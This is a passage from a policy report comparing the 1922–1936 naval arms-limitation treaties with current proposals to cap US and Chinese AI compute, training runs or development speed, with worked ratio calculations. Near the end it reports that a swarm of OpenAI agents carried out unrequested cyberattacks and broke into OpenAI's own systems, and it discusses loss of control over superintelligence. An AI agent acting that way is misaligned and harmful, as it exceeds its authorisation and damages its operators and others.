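| Britain | 0 | 5 |
| United States | 0 | 2 |
| Japan | 0 | 2 |
| France | 4 | 0 |
| Italy | 2 | 2 |
| Together | 6 | 11 |

### Wounded status

If Japan objected to its inferior rank, its leaders should have cared more about an equal ceiling than about equal fleets. Matsudaira told Simon that Japan still wanted a common upper limit but would never build up to it, and that agreement on the principle of parity would make a tremendous difference in Japan. After the notice, Saitō Hiroshi said Japan would discard half its navy in return for a common maximum, according to Papers Past's *Japan to Act*. Katō Kanji had written to a colleague in February 1930 that the real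 issue was no longer naval power but "our national prestige and credibility".

However, the navy had asked for 70 per cent since 1907, which would also have left Japan inferior. Equality became Japan's official demand only in the 1930s. The navy had also helped to create the public anger that it cited. *Return to great power competition* describes a publicity campaign in which well-connected journalists argued the factions' cases during the 1920s. The navy joined the public debate directly from mid-1933. Grew noticed that Japanese newspapers insisted the country could not defend itself with less than parity while boasting that its navy could already beat the American one.

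Matsudaira's promise that Japan would not build up to the limit was also not binding. The British suggested that each government commit itself to a building programme, which would have allowed equality in principle while the fleets still differed, but he did not think Tokyo could accept a binding commitment. Japanese leaders may have seen such a contract as a way of keeping the old ratio, or they may have wanted to keep the option of building more.

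### A changed military calculation

The navy's planners thought new ships were weakening the protection that distance gave Japan. In late 1929 the General Staff's Operations Division studied the 10,000-ton cruiser, which could steam much farther than older types. Such ships could link the previously isolated American outposts in Hawaii, Guam, the Philippines, Samoa and the Aleutians. The planners wrote that the Pacific had been "seemingly reduced to an American lake".

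American building plans were another reason. Japan had come close to equality by 1932 only because the United States had not built up to its limits, and in March 1934 the Vinson-Trammell Act authorised it to do so. If the Americans built up to their limits while Japan kept to its own, Japan's relative strength would fall by a quarter or more without any breach of the treaty. The building holiday for battleships would also end in 1936, after which the 60 per cent ceiling would determine how many new ones Japan could have.

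Leaving the treaty made sense only if the United States would not then outbuild Japan. Grew believed that Japan's naval policy assumed the Americans would never build even to treaty strength, in which case the treaty was holding back only Japan.

Japan's plans for larger ships fit this explanation. The navy began designing *Yamato* in 1934, hoping to outclass any battleship the United States could send through the Panama Canal. That November, Matsudaira told Simon that Japan would find it very difficult to accept limits on ship types without limits on totals, because it might have to remain free to choose types. He also expected Japan to favour keeping the ban on new Pacific bases. Japan would then have kept the part of the 1922 bargain that protected it most without the restrictions on its fleet.

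But the military reasons for wanting more than 60 per cent were nearly as strong in 1922, when Japan signed the treaty. So they explain the navy's demand better than they explain why the government stopped refusing it.

### The collapse of the settlement in China

The publisher's summary of *Sunken Treaties* (Goldman, 1994) distinguishes two strategies of arms control. One combines limits on forces with the settlement of political conflicts, and the other uses technical limits alone. Thomas Buckley's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer argues that Hughes followed the first strategy in 1921 and that later American governments switched to the second, after which the settlement "died a slow, but sure death". Those governments pursued ratios at Geneva and London but did little to reinforce the Pacific and China treaties that had made the ratios acceptable.

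Japanese officers had always connected the fleet to China. Nomura's committee called the navy a "silent power" that could deter the United States from obstructing Japanese policy there. In 1928 the committee expected little obstruction, because it thought Americans were coming to sympathise with Japan's position. The conquest of Manchuria made that expectation much less realistic. The United States refused to recognise Japan's puppet state there, and in April 1934 a Japanese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Amau Eiji, warned other countries against giving China military or political help. The navy might now have to keep the Americans out of China, so it needed more strength than when it had expected their cooperation.

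Simon told Matsudaira that Japan was ending "the whole system on which Pacific peace had been built up". Matsudaira offered to continue the Four-Power Treaty on the Pacific islands, but the US State Department memorandum records no similar offer for the Nine-Power Treaty, which was supposed to protect China.

The conquest of Manchuria cannot have started the navy's revolt, because the Supreme Military Council recorded the navy's opposition to the London limits fourteen months before the army moved. But the conquest helps explain why the revolt succeeded. In 1930 the cabinet could still argue that cooperation with Britain and the United States brought Japan security and trade. By 1934 Japan had quarrelled with both over China, the Depression had cut its trade, and politicians who defended cooperation risked being shot.

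Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, remarked that refusing to renew the London treaty would have been far less serious than ending the Washington one. The navy's war plans are enough to explain a refusal to renew the London treaty. For Japan to abandon the whole system, its leaders also had to stop valuing good relations with Britain and the United States, and the break over China best explains why they did. Concern for Japan's status helps to explain why they demanded equality when their planners had long asked for 70 per cent.

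### Why other countries lived with lower ratios

France and Italy had a ceiling only a third as high as Britain's, and France particularly resented being level with Italy. But neither started the new battleships it was allowed until the 1930s, so the limit did not hold them back in the 1920s. They were free to build other ships because they had not accepted the tonnage limits agreed in London. By contrast, Japan had accepted limits on every main type of ship and had nearly reached them.

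France and Italy were also each other's main naval rivals. For Italy, a ratio equal to France's was a diplomatic success. France disliked the arrangement, but if it had given notice, the treaty would have ended for Italy too. Both countries instead waited for the treaty to expire and then refused to renew the ratios. Their resentment helped to end the system, though Japan took the blame for giving notice.

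Germany accepted an even more explicitly inferior position. In an exchange of notes on 18 June 1935, it agreed to keep its fleet at 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage. The limit for submarines was 45 per cent, though Germany could claim equality after discussing the matter with Britain. The ratio was supposed to be permanent, whatever other countries built, so Germany's ceiling would rise whenever Britain's fleet grew. Hitler had proposed the 35 per cent limit himself in a speech that May.

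The Treaty of Versailles had allowed Germany only six small battleships and no submarines, so 35 per cent was an increase, and its shipyards would need years to reach it. Japan's 60 per cent was much higher, but it was less than its navy had long demanded. Countries seem to judge a ratio by what they had or expected before, and by how soon it will limit their building.

The Anglo-German Naval Agreement lasted less than four years. Hitler renounced it in April 1939, after Britain had guaranteed Poland's independence. The German surface fleet was still well below its ceiling, so the ratio was not yet holding Germany back. This case therefore supports the view that naval limits depend on a political settlement.

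### Whether equal limits would have lasted longer

The 10 per cent rule for distance and the square law give a rough idea of what equality would have meant in the Pacific. The table uses the same assumptions as before. In the last column, a third of the American fleet is in the Atlantic.

| Ratio, US to Japan | Fighting strength off Japan | Fighting strength off Hawaii | Off Hawaii, a third of the US fleet absent |
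|---|---|---|---|
| 10:6 | 49:36 | 100:18 | 44:18 |
| 10:7 | 49:49 | 100:24 | 44:24 |
| 10:10 | 49:100 | 100:49 | 44:49 |

With equal fleets, each country would have had an advantage of about two to one in its own waters. Japan would have been safer than under the 10:6 ratio, but the American advantage off Hawaii would have fallen from more than five to one to about two to one. The Americans would have had to keep almost their whole fleet in the Pacific to stay safe there. They would also have lost any realistic hope of relieving the Philippines or putting naval pressure on Japan over China.

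The United States rejected equality on these grounds. In a statement replying to the notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), Secretary of State Cordell Hull contrasted equality of armament with equality of security. His government supported equality of security, under which countries with different coasts and commitments need different fleets. It was less flexible about its own parity with Britain, which American instructions for the 1935 conference, published by the US State Department, treated as "settled once and for all".

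Britain had even more to lose, because it also had to defend itself in Europe. If Japan had 60 per cent of the British fleet and Germany 35 per cent, Britain could just match their combined fleets. With Japan at 100 per cent, those fleets would have outnumbered Britain's by 135 to 100. MacDonald told Davis that Britain was in the "front firing line" and hoped for more tonnage if the Washington system broke down.

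The two governments differed over tactics. Davis reported that Washington wanted the Japanese to go home without any concession, because militarists would present even a small one as a victory. Robert Craigie, a British diplomat, thought an open Anglo-American front would weaken the Japanese moderates, who needed to show that compromise was still possible. MacDonald believed the Japanese mainly wanted proof that their naval delegate, Yamamoto Isoroku, had stood his ground. None of them proposed to concede an equal ceiling.

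An equal ceiling might have helped most in 1922 or 1930. The ban on new battleships would still have kept the actual battle fleets unequal until 1937, and Katō Kanji would have lost his best public grievance. By late 1934, most of the officers who could have used such a concession to defend the treaty system had left the navy. Equality would have done nothing to settle the dispute over China, and it would have given Japan a larger fleet to use in that dispute.

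## Proposals to fix the balance of AI computing power

In 1934 Japan wanted a common upper limit on fleets, and the United States wanted to keep the treaty's ratio. Proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) now differ in a similar way. Developers train and run the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, whose combined processing capacity they call compute. American companies design the best of these chips, and the United States has many more of them than China. Some Americans want to fix the size of that lead, and some want to widen it. Others would give it up for an agreement that slows AI development in both countries.

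### Four kinds of limit

A fixed ratio keeps the parties' compute in a set proportion, such as 10:1, but does not limit the total. The 1922 treaty could stop a building race because it combined its ratio with tonnage ceilings. A freeze holds each party at what it already has, as Article XIX did for Pacific bases. A common ceiling gives every party the same maximum, such as the treaty's limit on the size of new battleships.

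A growth cap limits how fast each party can add to its stock of AI chips. The naval treaties had no such rule and hardly needed one, since a battleship served for twenty years. Stocks of AI chips can double in less than a year, so the permitted growth rate may matter more than the total on any given date.

Suppose that a leading country has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10, and that each multiplies its stock by 2.5 every year unless a limit prevents it. The table shows how much compute the two countries would have after six years under each kind of limit. The calculation is original to this report and uses round numbers.

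| Limit | Leader after six years | Follower after six years | Ratio | Years the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio of 10:1, both growing 2.5-fold a year | 24,414 | 2,441 | 10:1 | 2.5 |
| Freeze | 100 | 10 | 10:1 | Never, while the freeze lasts |
| Common ceiling of 1,000 units | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1:1 | 0 |
| Growth cap of 1.5-fold a year | 1,139 | 114 | 10:1 | 5.7 |

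Only the common ceiling, of these limits, removes the lead. The leader reaches 1,000 units after about 2.5 years and has to stop, and the follower catches up about 2.5 years later.

A growth cap set in percentages preserves the existing ratio if both countries grow as fast as the cap allows. If the cap let each country add 100 units a year, countries starting with 100 and 10 units would have 700 and 610 after six years, and the larger country's proportional lead would have almost disappeared.

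### How a ratio translates into time

The last column of the table measures the follower's lag, the time it needs to reach the level the leader has today. Call the ratio *r* and the yearly growth factor *g*. If the follower has *F* units, the leader has *rF*. After *t* years the follower has *Fg*ᵗ, so it reaches the leader's present level when *g*ᵗ = *r*. Taking logarithms gives:

*t* = ln *r* / ln *g*

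With a 10:1 ratio and 2.5-fold annual growth, the lag is 2.303/0.916, or about 2.5 years. If both countries slow to 1.5-fold annual growth and keep the same ratio, the lag becomes 2.303/0.405, or about 5.7 years.

A fixed ratio therefore does not preserve the two sides' relative position on every measure. In this example, a mutual slowdown more than doubles the leader's advantage in time but shrinks the difference between the two stocks after six years from about 22,000 units to about 1,000. The follower could rightly complain that the deal had pushed it years further behind, and the leader could rightly complain that it had given up most of its margin.

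The better measure depends on what the governments fear. If they fear that one country will build a decisive system first, the lag shows how long that country would have the system to itself. If the two countries' AI systems will compete at the same time, for example in attacking and defending computer networks, the ratio is probably the better guide.

By the same formula, a leader gains little time by widening the ratio while growth stays fast. At 2.5-fold growth, each doubling of the ratio adds only nine months to the lag. A lag of 5.7 years at that rate would require a ratio of about 180:1.

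### Estimates of the American lead

Published estimates of the American lead over China range from 5:1 to 50:1, largely because they count different things. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, an April 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, puts the ratio of total compute between 9:1 and 12:1. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent, a ratio of 5:1.

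The gap is much wider in what each country's companies produce. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an estimate for the two leading chip designers, in which China's Huawei would reach 4 per cent of Nvidia's total in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

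The newest figures are forecasts from *Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published on 2 December 2026. They compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, including chips they rent abroad.

| | What the estimate compares | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Shares of world compute | 5:1 |
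| AI Frontiers | Total compute | 9:1 to 12:1 |
| Rhodium Group | Compute installed in the US and compute available to Chinese firms, 2027 | 7:1 or 12:1, depending on US policy |
| The Decoder | Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | 25:1 |
| McGuire | New production, 2026 | 50:1 |

China's stock is larger than its production suggests because Chinese firms have also bought, rented and smuggled American chips. Even the figures for production are uncertain. According to AI Frontiers, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000.

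A country's lead in chips can also be larger than its lead in AI. McGuire puts China only eight months behind the United States in AI. If compute alone determined progress and grew 2.5-fold a year, an eight-month lag would correspond to a compute ratio of less than 2:1. Chinese developers are thus doing far better than their share of the world's chips would suggest. McGuire attributes this partly to smuggling and "distillation attacks", in which a developer copies the abilities of a rival's model by training its own on the rival's answers. A limit on chips would not stop distillation, so the two countries could keep a 10:1 ratio in compute while the gap between their best models closed.

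### American controls that aim at a ratio

The United States already limits the chips that its companies can sell to China, but its goal has changed twice since 2022. Before then, according to AI Frontiers, American governments generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in important technologies. In 2022, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, declared that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The second Trump administration has returned to the older approach and reportedly planned to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best available.

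In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The following month his administration issued a rule that lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States. This 2:1 ratio applies to sales of one chip, not to the two countries' total compute. AI Frontiers estimates that the rule could still allow about two million sales.

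The difference between sales and stocks is large when stocks grow quickly. If the country with 100 units of compute grows its stock 2.5-fold in a year, it adds 150 units. A rule that let its rival, which has 10 units, buy half as many of every kind of chip would give the rival 75 more, and the ratio would fall from 10:1 to about 3:1 in that year. The actual rule has a smaller effect because American customers are moving to newer chips that it does not cover. But AI Frontiers warns that the gap would narrow further if the government later applied the same 50 per cent to those chips.

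The commentary therefore proposes to limit total compute. It would let American companies sell chips about as good as the best ones China mass-produces, but would cap the number sold to keep the American lead at around 8:1 or 9:1. That lead is slightly smaller than the commentary's estimate of the current one, which leaves room for some exports. The aim is to keep Chinese customers using American products without letting Chinese developers catch up.

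Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), had proposed a stricter version in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that August (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He asked the government to hold China's total compute to 10 per cent of America's. Officials would add up the chips China made and those it bought, and would judge each export licence by how much it would add to the total. Each year the intelligence agencies would estimate how many chips China could make and how good they were.

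The letter also calls for "an overwhelming and ever-widening gap", so it proposes a minimum lead rather than a fixed ratio. Unlike the 1922 treaty, which capped the Americans too, the proposal would let the United States move further ahead while limiting China to a tenth of the American total.

Moolenaar's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (April 2026), goes further. The Commerce Department would normally refuse any licence that pushed the combined AI hardware of China, Russia, Iran and other "countries of concern" above 5 per cent of the American total, a ratio of 20:1. The count includes chips that Chinese firms use remotely in other countries. If China alone already has between 8 and 11 per cent of America's compute, as AI Frontiers' range implies, the department would normally refuse every licence from the first day.

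The bill also limits the quality of each exported chip to 110 per cent of the best chip that a country of concern makes in large enough numbers to meet a quarter of those countries' combined demand. If no chip meets that test, the department must refuse all exports. The H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's leading 910C, so the bill would almost certainly bar its export.

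| Control | What it limits | Lead it aims to keep | China's lag at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of January 2026 | Sales of the H200 to China | None in total compute | No set lag |
| AI Frontiers | China's total compute | 8:1 or 9:1 | 2.3 to 2.4 years |
| Moolenaar's letter | China's total compute | At least 10:1 | At least 2.5 years |
| Moolenaar's bill | Total compute of all countries of concern | At least 20:1 | At least 3.3 years |

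The choice between 8:1 and 20:1 makes a difference of about a year by this measure. Errors in counting could matter as much. If China has one-twelfth of America's compute, a 10:1 limit leaves room for sales that would increase its stock by a fifth. If it has one-ninth, it is already over the limit and can buy nothing. Both figures are within AI Frontiers' range. The commentary adds that an annual estimate would make mistakes worse, because the government would approve or block a whole year's orders based on one wrong number, and any chips sold would last several years.

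All these measures are American decisions that China has not accepted, whereas Japan signed the 1922 treaty. Without China's agreement, the United States can stop chip sales when China's share gets too large, but it cannot remove the chips that China makes for itself.

Rhodium Group forecasts the American lead in AI computing power under two scenarios. In the first, Washington strictly enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The lead reaches 12:1 in 2027, then either grows to 17:1 or falls to 5:1 by 2030, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production. In the second, the administration makes deals with China and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through American cloud companies. The lead then falls from 7:1 in 2027 to 5:1 or 3:1 in 2030. Even under the stricter policy, the lead in 2030 could therefore be only half of a 10:1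 target.

Opponents of tighter controls, including Nvidia's former head Jensen Huang, argue that the controls speed up China's move to its own chips. If so, enforcing a minimum lead would shorten the period when China most needs American chips, which is also when the lead would be easiest to enforce. Supporters reply that China is trying to become self-sufficient whatever Washington does. Rhodium Group expects Beijing to keep doing so regardless, which weakens Huang's argument but does not settle how much faster China would move under pressure.

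### A wider lead before any deal

McGuire thinks the United States should increase its lead before negotiating. He argues that China cares more about catching up than about the dangers of AI. He says it would treat any limit on its abilities as arms control, which its military strategists have described as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. He writes that at the only official dialogue on AI under Biden, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

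McGuire would close the gaps in export controls until the American lead in AI had grown from eight months to 18 or 24. China might then see talks as a way to restrain a dangerous American advantage, and accept limits on itself in return for "even modest constraints" on the United States. Until then, he would limit talks to safety and keep export controls off the agenda.

This resembles Costlow's explanation of why Japan accepted a low ratio. But Japan's navy minister had given up on winning a race before the 1921 conference, and there is no record of Chinese leaders doing the same. McGuire himself says they think they can close the gap. Tighter controls might change their minds, or might lead them to spend more on chip factories.

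McGuire's case also has a verification problem. He says any agreement China signed today would be impossible to verify. But once the American lead has widened, he expects China to comply because it would fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating. His plan therefore depends on AI making cheating much easier to detect, and he offers no evidence that it would.

Like McGuire, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein are interested in putting pressure on China, but they expect a different bargain. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), they argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, and to use that threat to obtain limits on both countries.

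Goldstein and Salib's prediction fits Japan's eventual rejection of its ratio, although Japan put up with second rank for more than a decade first. It also counts against negotiating the 10:1 limit. The United States can impose such a limit for as long as its chips are indispensable, but China would have little reason to agree to it. If the prediction is right, a negotiated agreement would need to promise China equality at some point, or limit something other than each country's share of compute.

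### A common ceiling on training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards AI much more capable than people, possibly for decades, until developers knew how to build it safely. The institute has long warned that such AI could cause human extinction.

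Scher and colleagues would limit the size of each training run, the process that produces a new model. They measure size in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a run uses. The coalition would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Developers have already exceeded the upper limit. By the estimates the proposal cites, China's DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

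Developers in both countries can therefore already reach the ceiling, and the United States would not be allowed a larger training run even with ten times as many chips. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the proposal's drawbacks, but accept it because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous, and because a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

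The ceiling would still leave the United States with more chips for running permitted AI systems. The United States would also have an advantage in a breakout, since a country with ten times the compute could carry out a forbidden training run much sooner after leaving the agreement. The proposal is meant to reduce this danger by having the coalition locate existing chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones. These measures would be far more intrusive than anything in the naval treaties.

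Better methods could also weaken the ceiling. Researchers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of training compute, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a stronger model in a few years than it does now. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some kinds of AI research, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can do research without a large facility.

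### Pacing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without giving up the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

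*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. On China, he recommends coordinating on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so has a commercial interest in those controls, though he is also asking for limits on Anthropic.

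Pacing is a kind of growth cap that applies to the abilities of AI models and not directly to compute. The idea was vague when it first became popular. In July 2026, an open letter from AI company employees called for an international effort to "deliberately pace" AI development, but the Center for American Progress notes that the letter left the mechanisms undefined.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested several proposals. One would make companies devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to serving outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research that they had to publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Another would let companies use AI in their research only if its training had finished at least nine months earlier. A temporary pause could come first, and a limit on the total risk each company creates could come last.

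These rules would slow American companies without changing how many chips they owned, so the ratio of total compute is a poor guide to the rules' effect on China. If American developers could use only 5 per cent of their compute to improve their models, a country with a tenth as much compute could match them by using half of its own. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would help developers as much as using another 5 per cent of their compute, but the developers' rivals could read that research too.

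The group still thinks pacing at home would slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. It recommends moving to an international version as early as possible.

The same problem arises if pacing slows the growth of compute. Suppose the leader in the earlier example slows to 1.5-fold annual growth while the follower continues at 2.5-fold. The ratio then falls by a factor of 2.5/1.5 each year, and a 10:1 lead disappears in ln 10/ln 1.67, or about 4.5 years. If the leader stops growing altogether, its lead lasts 2.5 years. The leader's advantage in time grows to 5.7 years only if the follower also slows to 1.5-fold growth.

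This is why Amodei's call for slower development goes together with strict export controls. Rhodium Group likewise summarises Anthropic and its allies as reasoning that the United States can slow its own development only if something slows China at the same time. Beijing might see the package as a request to accept a longer lag for the sake of safety. An agreement that slowed both countries would be easier to present as fair if it also let China's share of compute rise over time, but Amodei does not propose that.

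### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The two governments have so far agreed to talk about AI, warn each other of accidents and keep people involved in military decisions. They have not agreed to limit compute, training or the speed of development.

In 2024, under Biden, the United States and China agreed that a human, not an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire considers this a sensible step but a poor model for harder agreements, since he doubts that either country would give up the benefits of AI in any other military activity. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke 2026) reports that official talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years.

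Trump and Xi Jinping revived the talks when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. They set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

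Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, a week before the next meeting. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges would not limit what either country could build. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

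After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On its face, this goes well beyond the promise about nuclear weapons, but it would be much harder to check, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer has considered an AI system's advice or merely approved it.

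Each government suspects that the other will use safety talks to gain an advantage. McGuire sees the talks as a Chinese attempt to gain access to American technology. Thorbecke reports that before the September summit, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that the talks could become another American attempt to contain China's rise. Thorbecke wants the two governments to keep the talks separate from their economic competition.

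That separation will be difficult while the United States is changing the balance of compute on its own. A few days before Trump left for Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued what Rhodium Group calls the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. It restricts Chinese developers' ability to rent American compute in overseas data centres, requires licences for exports to five countries from which chips might reach China, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. On 23 November, three days after Bessent described the agreement on military AI, the department blacklisted seven firms in Southeast Asia, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

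## Where the naval comparison holds for AI and where it breaks down

The United States and China have not yet tried to negotiate anything like the Washington treaty. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and incident channel Trump and Xi set up in September 2026 include no enforcement or verification and leave the balance of AI power as it was. To limit AI itself, the two governments would need something to count, and each would have to believe that it could live with its share, notice a breach and respond in time. The naval powers met these conditions for battleships in 1922, at least roughly.

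### Counting chips

The R Street Institute argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) in a model is a poor guide to what it can do, and because research that complied with a treaty would look the same as research that broke it. NIPP, the institute where Costlow works, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over industrial inputs.

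But recent proposals would not count parameters. They would count chips, which are one of those inputs. The most detailed is If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany a 2025 book that warns of human extinction. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the draft also gives a formula for comparing different designs:

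score = 2 × *M* × *b*

A chip's score is 2 × *M* × *b*, where *M* is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps it performs each second and *b* is the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. A chip that performed twice as many steps per second on 8-bit numbers would score the same. In 1922, standard displacement similarly gave five navies one rule for weighing ships of different designs.

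A more serious objection is that better algorithms allow the same chips to produce more capable AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because its developer had needed far less computing infrastructure than American companies did. Anyone who had counted only China's chips would have underestimated its AI capabilities.

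Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds every year. A training run at a fixed ceiling would then achieve as much after three years as a run 27 times larger does today, and after five years as much as one 243 times larger. These improvements would weaken a ratio limit less. If both countries used the new methods, a 10:1 ratio in chips would still be 10:1 in effect, but if only the country with fewer chips had them, one year's improvement would reduce the effective ratio to 3.3:1.

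Tonnage was also an imperfect measure of strength, though the problem was milder. Captain Reeves of the US Naval War College rated the British battle fleet at three to six times the strength of the American one at long range, although the treaty gave both the same tonnage limit. R Street therefore holds AI to a standard that tonnage did not meet. But the 1922 treaty also limited quality by capping the size and guns of each new battleship and restricting how old ones could be rebuilt.

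The draft AI treaty copies some of this by capping the size of each training run. Like the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, it also restricts research. The naval treaties did not, so Japan could legally design *Yamato* while the limits were in force. The draft's rules can also change quickly. In an emergency, the head of its proposed agency could change the compute thresholds immediately, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the agency's council approved it. The Washington treaty, by contrast, provided for a conference on technical developments eight years after it came into force.

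Chips are a usable unit, but their value changes much faster than that of a ton of battleship did. Unlike battleships, they also have civilian uses. Finance ministers wanted naval limits because each cancelled ship saved money, whereas a cap on chips would cost companies sales and governments tax revenue. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares AI with the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, which governments agreed in 1987 to phase out, and guesses that the AI industry is about thirty times larger.

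### Whether second place is safe

Japan could accept a battleship fleet 60 per cent the size of America's because it could still hope to defend its own waters. If the first country to build superintelligence gained lasting dominance, a smaller share of compute would not offer similar security. A country with 90 per cent of its rival's chips might finish only a few weeks later and still fall under its rival's lasting control.

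*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this argument in mathematical form by comparing the race with a nuclear standoff. Suppose that a nuclear first strike costs *I* to prepare and succeeds with probability π, in which case the attacker gains *V*. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker *D*. Striking pays only if:

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / π

With *I* = 1, *D* = 100 and a 10 per cent chance of success, victory would have to be worth more than 910, or about nine times the damage from retaliation. The threat of a second strike therefore makes waiting safe. Waiting is dangerous in the AI race under the paper's assumption that the winner dominates in every domain and the loser is left with almost nothing and no means of retaliation.

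The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), doubts that AI could enable a country to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off computer networks. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would protect China as the Pacific protected Japan. They would let China survive even if it fell far behind in AI, though they would not protect its economy or its influence abroad.

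In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND Corporation, Mazarr doubts that there will be a single winning moment and expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant AI system would have to wait for experiments to confirm its discoveries and for factories to make its inventions.

Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Kreps and colleagues, argues that what governments believe may matter more than whether Fearon and Mazarr are right. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat, but McGuire writes that both governments consider AI leadership "strategically existential". If McGuire is right, China may find second place intolerable even if it would be safe there, much as Japanese officers did when their fleet was at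 60 per cent.

Another reply to the winner-take-all argument is that an AI system that its builder could not control would harm the builder too. Scher thinks this sets superintelligence apart from nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage. In a small example of such harm, the OpenAI agents whose cyberattacks Amodei gave as a reason to slow down also broke into OpenAI's own systems, according to *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026).

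A simple calculation shows how far this shared danger would restrain a government. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *S* the value of coming second and *Q* the value to each country if both stop. Let *p* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and *D* the harm that each country then suffers. If the rival is certain to race, a government that could win compares:

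- racing: (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*
- letting the rival win: (1 − *p*)*S* − *pD*

The danger appears in both lines and cancels out. The government should race whenever winning is better than coming second, however terrible *D* is. But if the rival is certain to stop, stopping is better than racing alone when:

*p* > (*W* − *Q*) / (*W* + *D*)

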